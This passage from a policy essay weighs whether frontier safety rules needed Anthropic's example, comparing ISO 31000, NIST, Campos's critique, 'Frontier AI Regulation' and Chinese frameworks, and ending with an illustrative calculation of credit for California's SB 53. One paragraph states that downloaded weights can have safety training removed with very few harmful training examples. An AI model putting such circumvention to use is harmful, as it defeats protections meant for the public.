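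In the November essay, Amodei again defended Anthropic's record, as he had against Calvin in October. He wrote that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

On policy, their disagreement comes down to three points:

- **The separate compliance framework.** The November essay doesn't settle their earlier dispute about Anthropic's weaker framework for SB 53, though licensed testers would at least give someone else a say in what is good enough.
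- **State law.** Calvin objected that the draft would strip states of powers they already have. Amodei's essay largely accepts his position by letting states go further in most areas.
- **Stopping a dangerous model.** Calvin thought the draft made this absurdly hard. Amodei now wants the government to be able to act on unacceptable risk, without the draft's condition that a catastrophe be imminent.

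A record of costly choices is good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but it doesn't answer Calvin's complaint about the bill, because a company can give up revenue for safety and still ask for legal terms that protect it from the government. Calvin seems to have been right on the last two points, or at least Amodei ended up close to his position.

Other critics see the whole plan as self-interested. Hot Air argues that Anthropic wants regulation that would depend on evaluators with close financial and personal ties to the company. It exaggerates in describing these institutions as under Anthropic's control, but the ties do exist, and Karnofsky's work with both METR and Anthropic is an example. Government licensing, and a regulator that assigns evaluators instead of letting companies choose them, would partly answer the objection.

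### Bills before Congress

None of the competing federal proposals had become law when Amodei published his essay. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI. Casar wrote in response to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

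The main obstacle to a compromise is disagreement over whether federal law should override state law. Cimino says some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't limit regulation, while Democrats have largely resisted overriding the states. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued that a broad override would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, when its supporters could not find 50. It recommended trading federal rules on frontier safety for a narrow override limited to the same subjects. Anthropic's draft was fairly close to that trade. After the summer's incidents, however, many safety advocates thought they could get a stronger law without giving up as much.

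The White House has not endorsed any of these bills. Its new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so its findings are due around the start of February 2027.

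## Whether people outside the developers could have supplied the same templates

The race-to-the-top theory's final claim is that good rules required a safety-focused company at the frontier. If academics, nonprofits or officials could have produced much the same rules on their own, Anthropic's example is a much weaker justification for the faster AI development that came with it.

A template has to supply four things before a legislature can use it:

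1. the idea, such as requiring stronger safeguards once a model has dangerous abilities;
2. the technical detail, including which abilities count, how to test for them and which protections are good enough;
3. proof that a company can follow the rule at a bearable cost;
4. enough consent from the industry for the rule to become law.

Outsiders have written many templates since 2023, but most of these outsiders had already read the developers' policies, so their work is weak evidence of what they would have written without those policies. Documents from before Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) of September 2023 are better evidence.

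### ISO 31000 and the NIST framework

ISO 31000 is an international standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation. An organisation that follows it first decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies its risks, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and compares the results with the limit it set. If a risk is too high, the organisation can remove the source, make the harm less likely or less severe, or decide not to start or continue the activity. It keeps monitoring the risk and reports what it finds.

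A related standard, ISO/IEC 23894, applies this process to AI. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) notes that both standards contain the four main components of developers' safety frameworks. The basic structure therefore existed before any developer wrote a safety framework.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It also advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, until they can manage those risks. A US government document therefore included a general condition for stopping eight months before Anthropic's pause commitment.

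But neither document would help much with a particular model, because both supply the idea and leave nearly all the technical detail to someone else. Suppose a new model helps novices write better but still faulty plans for a biological weapon. Under ISO 31000, the company would compare the risk with its limit, but the standard doesn't specify what the limit should be, how to test the model or how well to protect the model's weights. A company could follow every step, choose a very high limit and release the model.

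### Campos's case for ordinary risk management

Siméon Campos, who later helped SaferAI grade the twelve company frameworks, argued in 2023 that developers should have built on these standards instead of inventing RSPs. He had spent several months studying safety in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, and was helping to write European and international standards for AI. He compared METR's outline of an RSP with ISO 31000 and made three main criticisms.

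The first problem was that RSPs set no limit on the probability of harm. A proper limit might be a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. A capability threshold instead describes something a model can do, such as help people with a life sciences degree make a weapon. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if the model could help only a tenth of those people, a question that can't be answered without a stated level of acceptable risk.

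He also thought developers needed a systematic way to look for unforeseen dangers. Serious nuclear accidents have often involved failures, or combinations of failures, that engineers did not expect. An RSP that starts from a short list of dangerous abilities could similarly miss dangers that are not on the list.

Campos's third complaint was about the escape clause, which lets a developer continue if its rivals are reckless. He pointed out that every company can find a reason to consider itself the responsible one. One company might say it needs to be at the frontier to do safety research, and another that it is preventing a few firms from controlling AI. He didn't think any company should decide for everyone else whether to accept a higher risk of catastrophe.

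American regulators expect a nuclear reactor design to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Nobody could calculate a similar figure for a language model in 2023. Campos saw that ignorance as a reason for caution, but it also meant that his preferred template required a number nobody knew how to produce. An if-then commitment lets a company act on a test result without that number. Early nuclear engineers had the same difficulty, because reactors failed too rarely for anyone to measure the failure rate, and they developed their methods by trying to estimate it anyway.

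Campos conceded that experts from other industries considered the ISO standards weak, and that the work on RSPs would help fill in the details for AI. He also noted that no AI developer had implemented the existing risk management frameworks. This supports the race-to-the-top theory more than he intended, because it shows developers can ignore a decent public template for years if nobody makes them use it.

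One defender of RSPs replied that everyone already agreed the existing policies were insufficient, and that the real disagreement was about whether putting RSPs into law would make stronger laws easier to pass later. The defender thought it would, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new opportunities. Campos thought there might be too little time for that. He also expected companies to push for a weak version, and officials to accept it because they couldn't easily tell it from a strong one.

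Evan Hubinger wrote in *RSPs are pauses done right* that he had seen far more progress from approaching developers first than governments first, though he wanted people to do both. He was writing in 2023, when governments had only just begun to work on the problem.

Later events give each side some support. California's 2025 law did not stop Illinois from adding an audit in 2026 or Congress from considering stronger bills, so opportunities did keep coming. But the states left out the halting condition, the kind of weakening Campos had feared. Developers also did little about his main complaint. Two years later, Stelling and colleagues still gave them low marks on stating their risk tolerance.

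Outsiders still often start from traditional risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it a useful way to identify, analyse and reduce the dangers of frontier AI. Traditional risk management has also influenced the vocabulary of the EU Code.

### "Frontier AI Regulation", July 2023

The fullest early proposal for a law came two months before Anthropic's policy. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, wanted governments to create safety standards, collect information about frontier development and make sure that developers complied. Their first set of standards would have required developers to:

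1. test models for dangerous abilities and for whether people can control them;
2. let outside experts examine the models;
3. follow a standard procedure that decides, from the assessed risk, how a model may be deployed;
4. repeat the assessment and update the protections when new information appears.

The third requirement is close to an if-then commitment. The outcome could be unrestricted release, release with safeguards or no release. A government could enforce the standards by auditing companies and by fining or publicly naming those that broke the rules. For the most dangerous activities it could require a licence, as it does for aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The licence might cover development as well as deployment, because someone could steal a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be excessive for the systems of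 2023.

This template was in several ways stronger than the laws that followed, but outsiders did not write all of it. Eight of the 24 authors had a position at a company that develops AI or at its research lab: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI. A ninth worked on it while a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The other authors came mostly from universities and research institutes. Not every author endorsed every claim, and none spoke for an employer.

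None of the authors worked at Anthropic, though they thanked Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, for comments. The paper is therefore good evidence that the main ideas did not depend on Anthropic, but weaker evidence that they did not depend on developers. It also shows that some OpenAI staff had similar ideas before Anthropic had published anything for them to copy.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet had a robust, comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities. They suggested that developers try out safety practices with academics and civil society. The best practices could then become national and international standards, and eventually law. Like METR, they gave developers an important part. Their plan needed only some companies willing to experiment, and none of them had to be unusually concerned with safety.

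### Chinese frameworks

China comes closest to showing what officials do when they have no company policy to work from. In August 2023, a month before Anthropic's RSP, its internet regulator began requiring security assessments before companies could release certain generative AI services to the public. Zhang and colleagues explain that companies must also register their models and show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values" and avoid discrimination. A later national standard lists 31 categories of risk and sets numerical thresholds for the tests.

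These rules mostly concern what a model says to the public, not whether it could help someone build a weapon. But they show that a government can write detailed requirements for AI models and make companies assess the models before release, without waiting for a developer to act voluntarily. A government with fewer checks on its power can do this more easily than California can.

The Chinese documents closest to an RSP came later and borrowed from abroad. In July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning. One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents.

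The yellow line came partly from Anthropic. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an earlier paper that guided the laboratory's work, describes the idea as a way to "complement and extend" existing assessment frameworks such as Anthropic's RSP. The Chinese framework shows that a research institute could turn a developer's policy into a template for a whole industry, but because it drew on that policy, it can't show what outsiders would have written had Anthropic not existed.

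The laboratory also used its framework to test models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, five of them proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It sorts the results into three zones:

| Zone | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable risk | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Early warning | Stronger protections and controlled deployment |
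| Red | Intolerable risk | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control |

No model reached a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the one for persuasion and manipulation. For biology and chemistry, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and said a firmer answer would need more detailed work. Anthropic had been similarly unsure about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, so developers evidently face this uncertainty as well as outsiders.

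Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the analysis the following February in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), so the testing happened more than once. But the laboratory is only partly an outsider, because it also trains its own models.

In November 2026 Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, wrote a companion framework for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Z.AI was one of the Seoul signatories that missed the deadline for a framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives general guidance for developers, so it does not bind Z.AI. Still, Z.AI has now put its name to a text with thresholds and a halting condition, after a nonprofit had written most of the structure.

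The text also deals with open-weight models, a problem that Anthropic's example does not solve. A company that sells access to a model can filter dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's safety training by training it on a small number of harmful examples. Researchers have needed as few as ten unrelated training examples to defeat some methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could make an open-weight model do, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a model behind a company's own filters.

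In the yellow zone, they recommend a staged or restricted release instead of an open one. In the red zone, they say the developer should suspend the release and reassess the model. They give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

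China's government has its own, broader guidance. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the internet regulator guided the second version of this guidance, and two bodies under it published the text with help from research laboratories and technical organisations. The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, a danger that Amodei's proposed speed limit also addresses. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, credits research institutes and companies with helping to draft it. This process shows how officials can use companies' knowledge without letting one company write the first draft.

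### How much of the template outsiders supplied

The table compares the outside proposals on the same six elements used for the laws. The Chinese column combines the general framework with its open-weight companion.

| Element | ISO 31000 and NIST | Campos | "Frontier AI Regulation" | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | A process, with reports to those concerned | Reports to the people exposed to the risk | Disclosure, possibly compulsory | A public text for developers to adopt |
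| Capability thresholds | General limits on risk | Limits on how likely and severe the harm may be | Tests for dangerous abilities, with no set values | Red and yellow lines for named dangers |
| Safeguards tied to the thresholds | A range of ways to treat a risk | Whatever brings the risk below the limit | Protections that depend on assessed risk | Measures for each zone |
| Halting condition | Stop if the risk is unacceptable | Implied while the risk is above the limit | No release, or no licence | Suspension in the red zone |
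| Outside checks | Reviews, not necessarily by outsiders | Estimates by independent experts | Outside experts, audits and a regulator | Third-party audits for the most capable open models |
| Sanction for breach | None | None specified | Fines or loss of a licence | None |

Every outside proposal includes some kind of halting condition, so outsiders had no trouble devising or drafting one. American legislatures passed such a condition twice, and governors kept it out of law both times. The outside proposals are weakest where the rules need numbers, test procedures and particular protections.

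Those weaknesses correspond to the four things a template needs:

| Need | Did outsiders supply it? | Could they have? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Yes, before any developer published a policy | Yes |
| Technical detail | Partly | Mostly, if they had access to the models |
| Proof of bearable cost | Very little | No, but another large developer could have |
| Industry consent | No | No, though some governments can act without it |

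### The case that developers were necessary

Developers have a clear advantage on technical detail because they control the models. A good test of the worst a model could do requires a version without its safety training, and often further training to bring out dangerous abilities. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, in which people only question a model and read its answers, give only a minimum estimate of the harm it could do in the worst case. A full audit requires access to the weights. Shanghai AI Lab could test proprietary models, but it did not have access to their weights.

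Writing the document itself is easier. But even METR's free sample framework (2025) contains placeholder sections, because some details depend on a company's own models and staff.

The developers' best argument is that they can prove the cost of a safety measure is bearable. A nonprofit can build a filter in a laboratory, but it can't show that millions of customers will keep paying for a model that uses one. Anthropic did roughly that when it ran its biological weapons filters on its main products. As Stelling and colleagues put it, one company's commitment to a specific measure is evidence against the claim that the measure is impractical or premature.

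Anthropic never gave such proof for a long pause. Tse and colleagues' work on open-weight models suggests that the filters do little to help companies that publish their weights.

A developer can also divide the industry by supporting a bill. Legislators find it harder to believe that a bill will destroy AI companies when one of those companies supports it, and no academic can provide that kind of support, however good their template. Anthropic was the only major developer to publicly support California's SB 53, which is probably its clearest contribution that an outsider could not have made. But a developer doesn't need to have written the template to provide this support, and SB 53 came largely from others.

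### The case that they were not

Regulators in other industries write rules for products they could never build. A drug regulator can require a manufacturer to prove that a medicine is safe, and then examine the evidence, without having to invent the medicine or know in advance how to test it. The EU has regulated many products in a similar way since the 1980s, with laws that set the aims and technical standards that fill in the details. Anderljung and colleagues, who give both examples, add that regulators commonly draw on the expertise of private companies. But a regulator can demand that expertise from every company, so it doesn't have to wait for one to volunteer it.

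For some dangers, government scientists also know more than AI companies do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months. Independent examiners inside each company would then check the safeguards. The hazard levels would follow the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The biosafety levels also inspired Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and officials could have borrowed the idea directly in 2023. It is less clear that they could define the levels in six months, since Anthropic took far longer and still left its upper levels mostly undefined.

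Outsiders can also get access to models without relying on a safety-focused developer. OpenAI let outsiders test GPT-4 before Anthropic had an RSP, and the EU's AI Office no longer needs a company's permission to run its own tests. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

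A developer's template can also limit what a law requires. But the legislatures in California and New York passed release bans, which the governors rejected. Existing practice therefore seems to have served more as a convenient compromise once a stronger bill had met resistance than as a limit on what legislators attempted. Without the companies' frameworks, the governors might have accepted something stronger or signed nothing.

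Who wrote a template can also make it less acceptable abroad. CNA reports that when Amodei, Altman and Musk spoke in favour of slowing development in September 2026, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Chinese officials have their own reasons to object, but a standard from an international body or an independent panel would at least avoid that complaint.

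### Three different worlds without Anthropic's example

People who ask whether Anthropic made a difference often have different alternatives in mind, and the answer varies a good deal between them.

If no developer had adopted a framework, the EU's AI Act would still have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most advanced models. The Code's chairs would have had to work out the form of a framework from ISO 31000, METR's outline and proposals such as "Frontier AI Regulation". They could probably have done so in about the same time, but with fewer practical details.

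If no developer had adopted a safety framework, American states would have found it much harder to pass laws requiring them. California's legislators could not have written that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and companies could have argued more convincingly that the duties were unworkable. It seems plausible that legislation would have been delayed by one to three years, or never passed. But it seems unlikely that every developer would have refused to adopt a framework when METR was promoting the idea and the British government was asking for safety policies.

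**A less safety-focused developer goes first.** This is more likely. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, since several of its staff had helped write "Frontier AI Regulation" and it had other reasons to produce a framework. Without Anthropic's example, it might have published its framework later or written one that left more to its own judgement.

Even a long delay in publishing the first framework might not have mattered much to the law. Anthropic published its framework seventeen months before the Seoul deadline of February 2025. If no company had published one until that deadline, California's legislators would still have had frameworks to point to when they passed SB 53 seven months later, though less experience of how they worked. Anthropic's public support for the bill might have mattered more than its early start.

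If Anthropic had stayed behind the frontier, it could still have published an RSP. METR lists frameworks from Magic and G42, neither of which was a leading developer. And when Anthropic published its own policy, most people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 stronger than Anthropic's Claude 2.

The evidence about cost would have been weakened more. A company whose models are too weak to help with a biological weapon has no reason to install expensive filters to block such help, and a rival could say that the company's results don't apply to a more capable product. The company's political support would also have been less useful. If its revenue had been under SB 53's threshold of $500 million, it would have been recommending duties that mostly applied to other companies. However, it would have put less pressure on its rivals to develop AI faster.

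This third alternative is the fairest test of Anthropic's strategy because the company could have chosen it. It suggests that being near the frontier mattered little for the 2023 RSP and more for the 2025 safeguards and the politics of SB 53.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can show how much depends on these guesses. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a developer contributes to a law in two ways, by making it arrive some months earlier and by making it stronger or weaker.

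SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so by the end of 2030 it will have been in force for 60 months if nobody repeals it. Let *d* be the number of months by which the law would have come later without the developer. Let *s* be the strength of that later law, where 1 means as strong as SB 53. The developer's contribution, measured in months of a law as strong as SB 53, is then:

contribution = 60 − *s* × (60 − *d*)

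For example, if an equally strong law would have come a year later, the contribution is 60 − 48 = 12 months, or a fifth of the law's effect over the five years.

| Delay without the developer | Later law 20% weaker | Equally strong | Later law 20% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14.4 | 3 | −8.4 |
| 12 months | 21.6 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 24 months | 31.2 | 24 | 16.8 |
| No law before 2031 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

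If the law would have been equally strong without Anthropic, Anthropic's share of the credit depends only on how much later one assumes it would have passed. Someone who thinks OpenAI would have gone first, and that California would have passed much the same law three months later, should credit Anthropic with 5% of the law's effect, while someone who thinks the bill would never have passed should credit Anthropic with all of it. Both can accept every documented fact about who wrote and supported SB 53, because those facts don't establish how long the delay would have been.

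The strength of the alternative law matters more when the delay is short. With a delay of three months, the developer's contribution is almost five times as large if the alternative is 20% weaker than if it is equally strong. If outsiders would have produced a law 20% stronger, the developer does harm if it brings the law forward by less than ten months. Ten months is the break-even point because 50 months of the stronger law are worth the same as 60 months of the weaker one.

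The model leaves out the effect of competition on the speed of AI development. Suppose Anthropic brought the law forward by 12 months, but its rivalry with OpenAI and Google also brought dangerous AI systems forward by 12 months. Society would have gained no time between the law and the danger. A frontier developer gives society more time only if it speeds up the rules by more than it speeds up the technology, and nobody has a good measurement of either.

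The model also gives every month equal value, which probably overstates the benefit of an early start. A delay removes the first months of a law, while a weakness lasts until someone amends it, and AI models are likely to be more dangerous in 2030 than in 2026. An early start is valuable only if the law does something useful in the extra months. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, came after SB 53 took effect but probably fell outside its reporting rules.
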